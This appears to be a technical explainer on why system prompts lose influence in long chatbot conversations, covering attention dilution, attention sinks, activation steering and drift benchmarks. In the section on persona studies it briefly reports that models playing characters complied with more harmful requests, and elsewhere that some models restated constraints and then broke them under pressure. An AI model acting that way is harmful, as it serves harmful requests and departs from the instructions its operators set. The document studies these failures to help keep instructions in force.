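# Why system prompts lose influence in long conversations, and whether activation vectors can make it last

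## What are system prompts, attention and activation offsets?

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation to set a language model's instructions, role or persona, such as "Always reply in French". A chatbot with this prompt may answer the first few questions in French but, a dozen messages later, answer a question about London in English, even though nobody has withdrawn the instruction. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested for this kind of lapse in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. At a chosen point in a conversation, they asked the model "What do you do in London as a tourist?" and used a language-detection program to calculate the probability, from 0 to 1, that the answer was in French. Scores of this kind fell within eight rounds of conversation, a decline they call instruction drift.

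Users can also set rules, and a rule can cover something other than language. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for every reply to begin with the letter "o". The first reply does, but the second and third do not.

One proposed remedy turns the system prompt into a list of numbers and adds that list to the model's internal state while the model writes. The text of the conversation stays the same. To judge whether this could work, we need to know how a prompt influences a reply.

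### Where the prompt sits in the input

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text the size of a word or part of a word. Anthropic's tutorial *Tokens* splits "The tokenizer rocks." into five tokens: "The", "token", "izer", "rocks" and the full stop. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the model converts that number into a vector, which is a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers in a typical open-weight model. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, building the reply one token at a time.

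A turn is one message by one speaker, and a round is one user message and the model's reply. For each reply, the model's input is the system prompt followed by all the messages so far, in order, ending with the user message it is answering. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, explains that this input is a single sequence of tokens. A template inserts control tokens to mark where each speaker begins and ends. The guide's example starts with a system message asking for replies in the style of a pirate, followed by a question about eating helicopters.

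The system prompt is a stretch of ordinary tokens at the start of the conversation, labeled by a marker. Chat models learn what the markers imply from training text in this format. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages*, a system instruction is meant to take precedence over a user message that conflicts with it. The same page explains how a developer can add another system instruction late in a conversation, but system prompts usually come before every message, and the problem of drift arises with prompts in that position.

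The system prompt usually remains in the model's input even when it loses influence. The context window is all the text a model can draw on when it writes, and Anthropic's *Context windows* says earlier turns are "preserved completely" as a conversation grows. The system prompt counts toward this window, which holds up to a million tokens on the company's current models. In OpenAI's documentation, developers likewise append each reply to the next request, so the model receives the whole exchange again.

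When a conversation nears the context limit, a service may replace the early part with a summary (Anthropic calls this compaction), and some chat applications discard the oldest text first. If an instruction is lost this way, that is enough to explain why the model stops following it. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) starts from a more puzzling case, in which every token of the system prompt remains available at every later step but its influence still fades.

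### Inside one layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer is a stack of layers; GPT-3 has 96. For each token position, the model keeps one running vector, which starts as the token's own vector. Each layer in turn reads this vector and adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream.

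A layer does this twice. If hᵢ is the residual stream at position i, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attention(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ(next layer) = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that processes each position separately, while attention combines information from different positions. Both only add to the stream, so whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

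*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) points out that attention is the only operation in which one token's vector can affect another's. A system prompt such as "Always reply in French" can therefore affect the computation at the five-hundredth token only through attention. That token can attend to the prompt directly, and it can also attend to tokens in between that attended to the prompt and now carry some information from it. The earlier replies are also in French, which makes more French likely whether or not the prompt still has any effect.

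Each layer contains several attention heads (eight in the main 2017 model), which work in parallel and add their results to the stream independently. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The queries and keys determine how much weight each position gets, and the values hold the content that the head passes along.

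Take the newest token, at position t. The head forms the dot product of its query qₜ with the key kⱼ of every position j from 1 to t, and divides by the square root of the key length d:

sₜⱼ = (qₜ · kⱼ) / √d

The result is a score, higher where query and key point in similar directions. A mask excludes all positions after t, so no token can draw on text that comes later. A function named softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

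aₜⱼ = exp(sₜⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sₜᵢ)

Each weight is positive, and because the denominator is the sum of all the numerators, the weights add up to exactly one. The head's output is the average of the values under these weights. With uⱼ for the value at position j,

oₜ = Σⱼ aₜⱼ uⱼ

and one more matrix maps oₜ back to the full width of the residual stream.

Suppose an attention head scores four tokens, and the exponentials of the scores are 5, 3, 1 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 10, gives weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, so half of the output comes from the value at the first position. The weights always sum to 1, so if the third token's score rises, the other three weights fall, even if their scores stay the same.

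Suppose the first two of these tokens are the system prompt. Their weights add up to 0.8, which is the head's attention share for the prompt. Li and colleagues define the attention share π(t) as the sum of the weights aₜⱼ over all positions j in the system prompt. It lies between 0 and 1, and each head in each layer has a separate value for each new token.

Splitting the sum for oₜ into prompt tokens and all other tokens shows why anyone would measure this quantity:

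oₜ = π(t) · ū(prompt) + (1 − π(t)) · ū(rest)

Here ū(prompt) is the weighted average of the values at the prompt's positions, and ū(rest) is the same average for all other positions. The attention share therefore scales the prompt's direct contribution to the head's output. It measures only weight. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separate from what it copies. A prompt token with a large weight but a small or uninformative value adds little to the output. The attention share also leaves out the prompt's indirect contribution, because information from the prompt carried in a later token's value counts toward ū(rest).

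### Stored keys and values

The model doesn't have to recompute every key and value for each new token, which would be very slow. Because of the mask, the vectors at a given position depend only on that position and earlier ones, so later text cannot change them. Laus and colleagues describe the standard procedure in two phases. First, the model processes the whole input in parallel and stores every layer's keys and values in memory, called the KV cache. Then, at each step of generation, it computes a query, key and value for the newest token alone, adds the key and value to the cache, and compares the query with all the keys there.

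The system prompt's keys and values are identical in the first and twentieth rounds, as long as the text before them is unchanged, so drift does not come from the stored prompt degrading. By the twentieth round, however, the query comes from a new token in a new context, and the softmax has to divide a total weight of 1 among many more keys.

The other consequence is that the prompt takes effect through repeated reading. A stored pair of key and value can contribute to attention at every later step, as *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) notes, and its contribution is recalculated each time. The same paper deals with the growth of this store, which is proportional to the length of the text. To save memory, some systems evict the pairs they rate as least important. Evicting part of the system prompt effectively deletes that part, as compaction can, and this is again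 a separate problem from the fading of a prompt that is fully present.

### Adding a vector to the residual stream

Researchers call the vectors inside a running model its activations. An activation offset, or steering vector, is a vector that someone adds to the residual stream while the model runs. If h is the stream at some layer and position, the model continues from

h′ = h + cv

where v is a vector of the same length as h and the number c sets the strength. A positive c pushes the model toward whatever v stands for, and a negative c pushes it away.

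In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) describes a vector that makes a model answer in German, an example close to the French chatbot. Akar computes it by averaging the difference between the activations on German texts and those on their English counterparts. The input does not have to mention German. The method assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept people can name corresponds to a direction in activation space, so a step in that direction strengthens the concept. Since each layer adds to the stream and passes it on, an offset at one layer reaches all the layers above it.

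The formula leaves four choices open, which *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) lists as direction, strength, layer and token position. The direction v determines what the offset is about. Strength and layer are usually chosen by trial and error. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), an early paper on the technique, tunes both and reports that the middle layers work best. Akar picks four layers at once for each model, in one case the 14th, 18th, 22nd and 28th of 36.

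Methods differ most in which token positions they change. The early method that Akar calls Activation Addition changes the stream at one token position, while a successor, Contrastive Activation Addition, adds its vector at every position during generation. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) copies one vector to all input positions and mentions using only the last token as an alternative. A constant offset has the same direction and strength at every position it covers. Steering with a constant offset, which *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) calls constant activation steering, is the simplest candidate for replacing a system prompt.

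A system prompt enters the input once, and the model has to read it again through attention at every later step, where the share π(t) scales its direct contribution. With a constant offset, the software that runs the model adds the same cv to h at every token, regardless of how much text came before. A system prompt requires only text, but Akar notes that steering requires the model's weights and the ability to change its activations at every generation step, which someone who reaches a model only through a chat window does not have.

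The formula doesn't depend on the conversation's length, which is why offsets might keep their influence in long conversations. But the reply can still change even though the same vector is added to the stream each time, because h already contains whatever the model has drawn from the conversation so far, and the later layers work on the sum. After forty messages in English, h may favour English much more strongly than it did at the start, while the push toward French is no larger.

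## Do instructions lose influence as a conversation grows?

An activation offset is worth adding only if system prompts do lose influence as a conversation grows. Li and colleagues built the first benchmark for measuring this. Two copies of one chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. The first copy plays the user and opens with a stock question such as "What's your take on celebrity culture?", and the second is the agent being tested.

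After the conversation ends, the researchers test each round by replacing the user's message with a probe question and having the agent answer it, given the conversation up to that point. Each system prompt has its own program for scoring the answers, such as a language detector for the French prompt. The probes aren't added to the original conversation, so a test at round five can't affect the one at round six.

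The benchmark has 100 system prompts in five categories: multiple-choice answers, the agent's character, the format of the answer, facts to remember, and the language to use. Some probes are neutral, like the London question for the French speaker. Others tempt the agent to break its system prompt, such as asking an agent told to respond with lots of joy to describe its most disappointing experience.

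Li and colleagues had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other, one as the agent and one as the user, with system prompts paired at random. Averaged over 200 conversations, the agent's score for following its own prompt fell as the rounds went by. GPT-3.5 drifted too. The agent also began to follow its partner's prompt, which it had never received. When the researchers asked it the probe question for that prompt, its score rose over the conversation. For example, a French-speaking agent with a joyful partner would tend to speak less French and become more joyful. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the partner's prompt did not explain the drift, after rerunning the experiment with an empty system prompt for the copy that played the user.

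### Longer conversations and newer models

LLaMA2 and GPT-3.5 are now several generations old, and eight rounds is a short conversation. Later tests run to 50 or even 100 rounds. (Their authors mostly call a round a "turn".)

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested how well eleven models followed constraints in 50-round conversations. They collected 1,446 constraints from real chat logs, such as "All responses must be snarky" and "Don't use any pronouns", and threw out any that models tend to satisfy without being asked. Simulated users asked an everyday question in each round, and a judge model checked every reply. When the user stated one constraint in the first message, average accuracy dropped by 26% between the first reply and the fiftieth. With three constraints from the start, it dropped by 38%.

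The drop reached 63% when the user introduced the three constraints one after another. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, since a reply counts as correct only if it satisfies every active constraint, which gets harder with each addition. But once all three were active, accuracy was lower than in the conversations that had started with three. This is hard to explain if instructions simply weaken with age, because two of the three constraints were more recent.

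In another condition, the user periodically replaced the constraint with a new one. Accuracy then returned to its first-round level, even at round 41, which suggests that the models could still follow instructions late in a conversation. But accuracy fell faster under the new constraint than it had under the first.

The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost much less accuracy than average. Its accuracy fell by at most 12% in the easier conditions, but by 25% with three simultaneous constraints and 40% with three successive ones. Some of the measured loss may come from a flaw in the design, because the software dropped the oldest text, possibly including the constraint, when a conversation outgrew a model's context window. But dropped text can't explain all of the loss. In a condition that mixed additions and replacements, no active constraint was more than 15 rounds old, and accuracy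 still fell by 27% on average.

These constraints all arrive in user messages. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest test of instructions in the system prompt, run on seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The system prompt assigns one of eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000 or Michael Scott, and the dialogue continues for more than 100 rounds. At ten points, the researchers branch off from the dialogue to ask the model a set of test questions. The longest dialogue was about 110,000 tokens, well within that model's context window, so the persona prompt always remained in context.

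Fidelity to the character declined on all three scales: knowledge of the character's background, style of speech, and staying in character. It declined more when the user asked for recipes and travel plans than when the user interviewed the character about itself. Over the dialogue, the models' personality test scores moved away from the character's and toward those of the same model with no persona. Their safety behavior also moved toward that of the model with no persona. Models playing a character complied with more harmful requests than that model at first, but refused more of them as the dialogue went on.

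*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) shows that instructions still lose influence over long conversations in newer models. It tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the most recent models in this literature, along with the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model plays a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. After every two rounds, four judge models rate 18 symptoms from 0 to 3 on a standard clinical questionnaire, for a total between 0 and 54. Without reminders, the mean total over 200 conversations fell from 27.5 after the second round to 7.6 after the fourteenth. Leins and colleagues chose personas with strong or moderate symptoms because milder ones had previously shown negligible drift, so the result applies to characters that differ a lot from the model's usual manner.

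### The model's own earlier replies

In all of these tests, the model also reads its own earlier replies, which may follow the instruction or break it. *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) separated this factor from length by scripting everything before the final message. The user's first message states a rule, such as "Respond in three sentences". Up to 49 rounds of trivia questions or small talk from existing datasets follow, and the last user message is the test. The researchers edited the scripted replies so that every reply follows the rule in one version and breaks it in another. A third version leaves the replies unchanged.

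The experiment covered Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 27B, and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3. Compliance depended more on whether the earlier replies had followed the rule than on whether the conversation stated it once, in every user message, or never. All four models complied most when the earlier replies had complied, and much less when they hadn't. When the earlier replies followed the rule, the two smaller models picked up the pattern from them, and stating the rule made little difference. The larger models depended more on the rule itself.

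A long conversation can therefore strengthen an instruction's influence as well as weaken it. An agent that has already replied ten times in French has ten examples to copy. If it then slips into English, it also has an example in the wrong language, and each further slip adds another.

### Which instructions fade most

Robinette and colleagues sort their 28 rules into style (a fixed opening word, bullet points, a set number of sentences), security (never say the password) and alignment (never use the word "hate"). Their most detailed scores come from conversations where the earlier replies follow the rule except for one violation that they planted five rounds before the end. In these conversations, Gemma 2 27B kept most of its compliance with the security and alignment rules but lost almost all of its compliance with the style rules.

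Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that prohibitions faded while requirements lasted. The security and alignment rules suggest the opposite, since most of them are prohibitions. Twelve models worked through a software-debugging session, and in the second round they read a file with eight formatting rules. Three rules required the model to begin with "STATUS:", include an incident number and end with a fixed tag. The other five banned things such as bullet points, headers and the word "however". Between round 5 and round 25, the user asked for a detailed report, and simple text matching checked it against all eight rules. Mistral Large 3 included the incident number every time, but its compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at round 5 to 33% at round 16. Three of the four models with rule-by-rule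 data showed this asymmetry.

| Instruction | Model | Early | Late | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style rules | Gemma 2 27B | 84% (round 10) | 2% (round 50) | Robinette and colleagues |
| Security and alignment rules | Gemma 2 27B | 65% (round 10) | 58% (round 50) | Robinette and colleagues |
| Style rules | Gemma 7B | 48% (round 10) | 47% (round 50) | Robinette and colleagues |
| Security and alignment rules | Gemma 7B | 61% (round 10) | 67% (round 50) | Robinette and colleagues |
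| No bullet points | Mistral Large 3 | 73% (round 5) | 33% (round 16) | Gamage |
| Include the incident number | Mistral Large 3 | 100% (round 5) | 100% (round 16) | Gamage |

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. A model no longer influenced by the rule "never say 'green'" will still avoid the word in nearly every reply, because it seldom comes up. Half of the final questions in Robinette and colleagues' test are similarly unlikely to prompt a violation (for the "green" rule, one of them is about gene therapy). A score of 58% is therefore weak evidence that the rule still affects the model's replies. By contrast, chat models produce bullet points by default when someone asks for a structured report. Compliance seems to fade when a rule goes against the model's default behavior, whether the rule is worded as a requirement or as a prohibition. That would fit the finding that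 personas slid back toward the plain model.

This doesn't explain why Mistral Large 3 never left out the incident number, since including it is hardly a habit either. The earlier replies may have helped, because each one that contained the number was another example to copy, whereas a reply without bullet points has nothing conspicuous in it. But Gemma 2 27B also had plenty of compliant examples, and by round 50 it had almost stopped following rules about things like opening words. The models are at least a generation apart, and the planted violation complicates the comparison, so it's hard to say which difference matters.

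There is little separate evidence on language instructions like the one in the French example. Li and colleagues include language as one of their five categories, but their main curve averages over all five. *SEQUOR* reports its results by the timing of the constraints, not by whether they concern language, style, format or length.

Facts to remember are the only kind of content that models seem to retain well, at least when the fact is the instruction itself. In *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025), GPT-4o was asked to repeat instructions from earlier in a conversation. Its average BLEU score (a measure of word overlap from 0 to 1) was 0.82, and 61% of its answers matched the original perfectly. When it failed to follow those instructions, it could evidently still retrieve them.

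### Where adherence holds

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tests whether models still respect constraints after repeated requests for revision. Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write a research proposal from a brief with five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget. In one condition, the user then just says "Continue." for the rest of the six rounds. In another, the user keeps asking the model to make the proposal more novel, strengthen the design or add a component. A judge model scores the final proposal from 0 to 4 on how well it respects the constraints.

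Proposals from a single round averaged 3.77. The average was 3.45 after six rounds of pressure and 3.66 after six neutral rounds of "Continue." The small decline in the neutral condition may come from a change of judge. Claude Opus 4.6 judged all the single-round proposals, but GPT-5.4 judged Claude Sonnet's proposals in the neutral condition, and it scores that model about 0.8 points lower than Opus does. With seven models in the average, this change alone would lower it by roughly 0.11, which is the entire gap. On this evidence, the requests made in the pressure rounds lower the score, and six rounds of conversation alone have no measurable effect.

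After each of the first five rounds, Kruthof also asked the models, in a side conversation, to restate the constraints. They did so almost perfectly, even the models whose proposals were breaking them. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the models could no longer read the brief, though it isn't strictly a test of memory because the brief was still in the context for them to copy. Under pressure, Llama-3.3-70B restated the constraints correctly and then stretched or broke at least one of them in 93% of runs, by Opus's scoring. GPT-5.4 did so in 8%, and pressure barely changed its average score.

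Other models have held steady for longer. Gemma 4 31B violated almost none of Gamage's rules in 363 trials, at any depth up to 25 rounds, and Gamage has no explanation for why it did so much better than the other three. Gemma 7B shows no overall decline between rounds 10 and 50 in the table above, although its compliance was only around 55%, which left less room to decline. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave their models new constraints at the end of long dialogues. Accuracy on these fluctuated, mostly without statistical significance, though it drifted downward when the dialogue had been about tasks. The persona set at the start of the same dialogues faded. Canaverde and colleagues likewise found, when they replaced a constraint, that models handle a new instruction better than an old one.

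### Gradual or abrupt

The averaged curves mostly show the gradual decline that "drift" suggests, but individual conversations may stop following an instruction abruptly. Suppose that ten conversations each follow a rule perfectly and then stop for good, with one stopping in each round from the first to the tenth. The average falls in ten equal steps from 100% to zero, though no single conversation declined gradually. Li and colleagues' French score could hide the same pattern. The language detector's probability for any one reply will usually be close to 0 or 1, so an average of 0.6 may well mean that six replies in ten are in French and four in English.

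If a model copies its own earlier replies, it may well stop following an instruction suddenly, because the first violation makes a second more likely. The style scores of Gemma 2 27B are consistent with this, since they fell from 84% at round 10 to 9% at round 25 and could not fall much further. But this is weak evidence, because the measurements are far apart and are also averages over many conversations.

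Some declines are fast at first and then slow down. Kruthof reports that adherence under pressure levels off after the second round, even though the proposals keep getting more complicated. He also cites Dongre and colleagues (2025), who found that drift settles at a stable level. In the ADHD conversations, the figures from Leins and colleagues imply a loss of about 8 points between the second and fourth rounds, then about 2.4 points every two rounds after that. They found that the decline had not leveled off by the end. One reason they suggest for the difference is that the user's requests in a task-oriented conversation keep restating the goal, whereas the friend in their scenario never restates the student's condition.

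The answer may also depend on the instruction. A model can drop a persona's 18 rated symptoms one at a time, but each reply either follows a rule about bullet points or breaks it. To answer the question for simple rules, researchers would need to report when the model first breaks the rule in each conversation and how often it starts following it again, but most of these benchmarks report averages by round.

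### What the measurements can miss

Of these tests, only those by Li and colleagues, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, and Leins and colleagues examine a system prompt in the ordinary sense. Robinette and colleagues use only user messages, which they list as a limitation. Canaverde and colleagues also put their constraints in user messages, and Gamage puts the rules in a file. System instructions could last longer because they take priority over user messages, but none of these experiments compares the same rule in both places.

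Another problem is that most of these tests use scripts or other language models as users, and a model is an unusual conversation partner. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate each other over 20 turns and found that some influenced their partners more than others. Claude Haiku drew other models toward its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Two copies of the same model moved toward an endpoint typical of that model, even without opposing roles. This matters for Li and colleagues' control experiment, where an empty prompt removes the partner's instruction but the partner is still a copy of the agent. The pair may drift toward that model's habits in a way that a conversation with a person would not.

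When two models talk to each other, some of the drift may also come from confusion about who said what. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) changed only how the software presents the history to each model, labeling every message as the model's own or its partner's. With GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus, this reduced persona drift, and in checks by human raters it eliminated "echoing", where one speaker starts to mirror the other. The agent that took on its partner's instruction in Li and colleagues' benchmark behaved very similarly.

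Most of the newer benchmarks use a model to judge replies, because text matching and language detection are reliable but only work for simple rules. Canaverde and colleagues tested their judge on replies with known answers. It correctly labeled 99% of the violations but only 88% of the compliant replies, which makes absolute scores too low. A constant error like this would not produce a downward trend by itself. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared 250 of their judge's ratings with those of one author and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

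Kruthof's results depend heavily on the judge. Opus found that GPT-5.4 restated the constraints and then departed from them in 8% of runs under pressure. GPT-5.4, judging its own runs, put the share at 42%. Human raters found 27 outright violations in 486 constraint checks where the judge model had found none. Both judges and the human raters agree that pressure lowers adherence, but how often models break their instructions is much less certain.

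Probe questions can themselves affect how well a model follows its instructions. Asking about London in a conversation about celebrity culture changes the subject abruptly, which may remind the model of its instructions or distract it from them. Leins and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which models stayed in character when asked directly about their persona, even as the persona faded from their spontaneous talk. A test that relies on direct questions would therefore understate persona drift.

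Measures of drift can also count reasonable changes as drift. Luo and Laban ask a persona about its worries, feelings and motives before the conversation and at intervals during it, convert the answers into vectors, and count the distance between them as drift. But a client who has exchanged twenty messages with a sympathetic counselor should feel somewhat different. The ADHD scores may have a similar problem, because a student who has already described losing the homework has less reason to mention it again.

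Finally, several things can grow at once in a longer conversation. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a study that includes an overview of the field, lists the number of instructions, the length of the input, the length of the answer and the course of the dialogue as separate causes of worse adherence. Gamage tried to separate the effect of input length from that of the number of rounds by adding 20 tool descriptions, about 10,000 tokens, to some of the debugging sessions. In his statistical model, the number of tokens in the context predicted failure, and the number of rounds added almost nothing to the prediction. The content of the text mattered too. For two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, he replaced the tool descriptions with neutral filler of at least the same length. He estimated that the meaning of the descriptions, rather than their length, accounted for 62% to 100% of the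 damage.

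## How does a longer context dilute attention to the prompt?

Gamage found that failures tracked the number of tokens in the context and hardly depended on the number of rounds. This fits the most common explanation of instruction drift. An attention head divides a total weight of 1 among all the tokens so far. The system prompt keeps the same number of tokens while the rest of the conversation grows, so the prompt's share of attention falls, which is called dilution.

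### Equal weights

Dilution is easiest to see in an attention head that gives every token the same weight. A prompt of P tokens in a context of n tokens then receives P/n of the head's attention. For a 200-token prompt, that is 20% in a context of 1,000 tokens and 1% in a context of 20,000.

Each doubling of the context halves the prompt's share of attention, so most of the loss comes early. The share falls by ten percentage points as the context grows from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, and by only nine more over the next 18,000. A longer prompt starts with a higher share, but that share also halves with each doubling.

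### Unequal scores

Trained attention heads don't weight tokens equally. Suppose every prompt token scores 3 points higher than every other token. Since e³ is about 20, each prompt token gets about 20 times the weight of any other token. A 200-token prompt then gets 83% of the weight in a context of 1,000 tokens, 17% at 20,000 and 2% at 200,000. The higher scores delay dilution, but once the other tokens outweigh the prompt, its share again falls almost in inverse proportion to the context length.

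To keep the prompt's share of attention constant, its advantage in attention scores would have to grow by about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) each time the number of other tokens doubled. The prompt's stored keys don't change, so the increase would have to come from the queries of new tokens. But a query can raise a score only by a limited amount, because the model computes queries and keys from vectors rescaled to a standard length, using matrices that are fixed after training.

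Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, give a short proof of what follows from such a limit. If all scores lie between m and M, the numerator of any attention weight is at most exp(M), and the denominator, a sum of n terms, is at least n · exp(m). Writing Δ for the spread M − m,

aₜⱼ ≤ exp(Δ) / n

Adding this up over the prompt's tokens gives a ceiling on its attention share:

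π(t) ≤ P · exp(Δ) / n

The same holds for any fixed set of tokens, a result Xiang calls the dilution lemma. An earlier paper, *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023), proved a similar limit on how sharply an attention head can focus in a long sequence.

The ceiling can be far above the prompt's actual share of attention. Veličković and colleagues ran Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, on about 4,000 tokens of code and found an average spread of 5.7 across its heads. For a 200-token prompt, that makes the ceiling roughly 60,000/n, which has no effect until the context passes 60,000 tokens and is still 6% at a million. The widest spread in any head was 14.8, and for that head the ceiling would have no effect until the context passed 500 million tokens. The proof guarantees that attention to the prompt is eventually diluted, but a head can avoid this for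 longer than any real conversation lasts.

Other ways of computing the weights avoid the ceiling. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero, so a fixed number of high-scoring tokens can keep their share of attention at any context length. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find the right document among a million tokens to dilution, and tries versions of softmax that adjust to the length of the input.

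### Attention sinks

An attention head often puts much of its weight on a token with almost no content, called an attention sink. The weights have to add up to one even when nothing in the context is relevant, and trained models tend to put the surplus on the first token, which is usually a marker for the start of the text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues in a model with 15 billion parameters, where the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer.

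*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains why the first token takes this role. Every later token can attend to the first token, and no other token affects its vector because it can attend only to itself.

An attention sink leaves less attention for the other tokens. If the sink takes half, a 200-token prompt's share at 20,000 tokens falls from 1% to about 0.5%. *FocuSFT* (2026) found that in a 4,096-token session with an AI agent, only 13.5% of the attention went to the content of the context, averaged over the model's 28 layers.

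Sinks also make attention shares harder to interpret, because the sink and the system prompt are both at the start of the context. If a researcher counts the sink as part of the prompt, the prompt's share can look high and steady even though most of that weight carries no information about the instructions.

Qiu and colleagues reduced the first token's share of attention to 4.8% by adding a gate, which lets an attention head scale down its output when no token is relevant. The gate acts after softmax, so the attention weights still sum to one and the ceiling still applies.

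### Attention shares in conversations

Li and colleagues measured the system prompt's share of attention, π(t), in LLaMA2-7B, a model with a context window of 4,096 tokens. They generated 12 conversations and plotted the share for one attention head, the 11th in layer 24, at every token of the agent's replies. The share stayed almost constant within each reply but dropped sharply from one reply to the next.

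If every token got equal weight, the prompt's share of attention would decline smoothly, whoever was writing. In a 2,000-token context, for example, it would fall by 9% while the agent wrote a 200-token reply, and by another 8% over a user message of the same length. In the actual conversations, the share fell in steps, and nearly all of the decline happened while the other speaker's message was being added.

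Li and colleagues also compared the model with its chat version, which Meta had trained further on human feedback. The chat version gave the system prompt a larger share of attention, but that share still declined over the conversation.

*Style Amnesia* (Lin, Chiang and Lee, 2025) measures attention in Step-Audio 2 mini, a model that listens and replies in speech. The user's first message told it to speak slowly throughout the conversation. On average, 8.55% of the model's attention was on that instruction in the first reply, then 1.70%, 0.90% and 0.59%.

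These figures look much like simple dilution. If the share is inversely proportional to the length of the context, its reciprocal should rise by equal steps when each round adds the same amount of text. The reciprocals are about 12, 59, 111 and 169, rising by 47, 52 and 58. The heads still may not weight all tokens equally, because a constant score advantage for the instruction would also give equal steps. With only one average per reply, we also can't tell whether the share was flat within each reply.

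### The cone argument

Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the steps. We can picture each token's vector as an arrow from the origin. A convex cone is a set of arrows that contains every sum and every positive multiple of its members, like all the arrows that fit inside an ice-cream cone. Earlier studies found that vectors inside neural networks tend to lie in a narrow cone. Li and colleagues assume that the system prompt's tokens lie in or near a cone with few dimensions.

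The theorem covers the text that the model writes itself. An attention head outputs an average of value vectors with positive weights. If every head's matrices map vectors in the cone to vectors in the cone, this average lies in the cone too, and so does the residual stream after the head adds its output. The same argument applies to the next layer and then to the next token, so the model's replies stay in the cone, apart from a slight widening because the tokens only lie close to it.

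User messages come from outside, so they can add arrows in new directions and widen the cone. Li and colleagues compare the volume of the original cone with that of the widened one. If the number of dimensions grows from d₁ to d₂, the ratio is at most about ε^(d₂ − d₁), where the small number ε measures how far tokens may stray from the cone. With ε = 0.1, three new dimensions would shrink the ratio to at most about a thousandth. They treat this ratio as similar to the attention share, which would then stay flat during a reply and drop after a user message.

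The proof greatly simplifies the model. It leaves out the MLPs and normalization steps, and takes the final residual stream, rescaled to length 1, as the next token's vector. The assumption about the matrices rules out heads that reverse or cancel a direction.

The user's messages are idealized as well. In one version, user tokens point in random directions, and the cone fills the whole space after a little more than 4D tokens, where D is the number of dimensions. For the 70B model, D is 8,192, so this takes about 33,000 tokens, eight times what fits in the context window. With 8,192 or fewer random directions, the cone can never fill a space of that many dimensions, so in a real conversation it can only widen partway.

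A bigger problem is that the cone describes the directions of the vectors, not how much weight each token gets. If a reply stays inside the cone and all its tokens get the same score as the prompt's, the prompt's share still falls as P/n, because the same total is split among more tokens. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they don't track how tokens are distributed within the cone. Their argument gives a reason to expect user messages to matter more than replies, but it doesn't explain why the share stays flat while the model writes.

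### Keeping the later text the same

An attention share measures how much weight the model gives the prompt, not how much the prompt changes what the model computes. Researchers can measure that effect by putting two different prompts before the same conversation and comparing the model's computations. If the conversations also differed, any difference in the computations might come from the replies rather than the prompts.

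In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B write the first 100 tokens of poems on 1,089 animal topics and recorded the probability of each token. Then they fed the same poems back to the model after a prompt to rate the poem instead of writing one. On average, the probabilities under the two prompts differed most at the start of the poem. According to the curve they fitted, the difference halved between the 10th token and the 100th.

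The fitted curve declines exponentially toward a floor, but the height of that floor is very uncertain. In all four of the other models tested, the rating prompt made more difference at every token than rewording the writing prompt did. The gap narrowed as the poem went on but did not close in Gemma 2 9B or Qwen2.5 7B. A hundred tokens is too few to show whether it would last.

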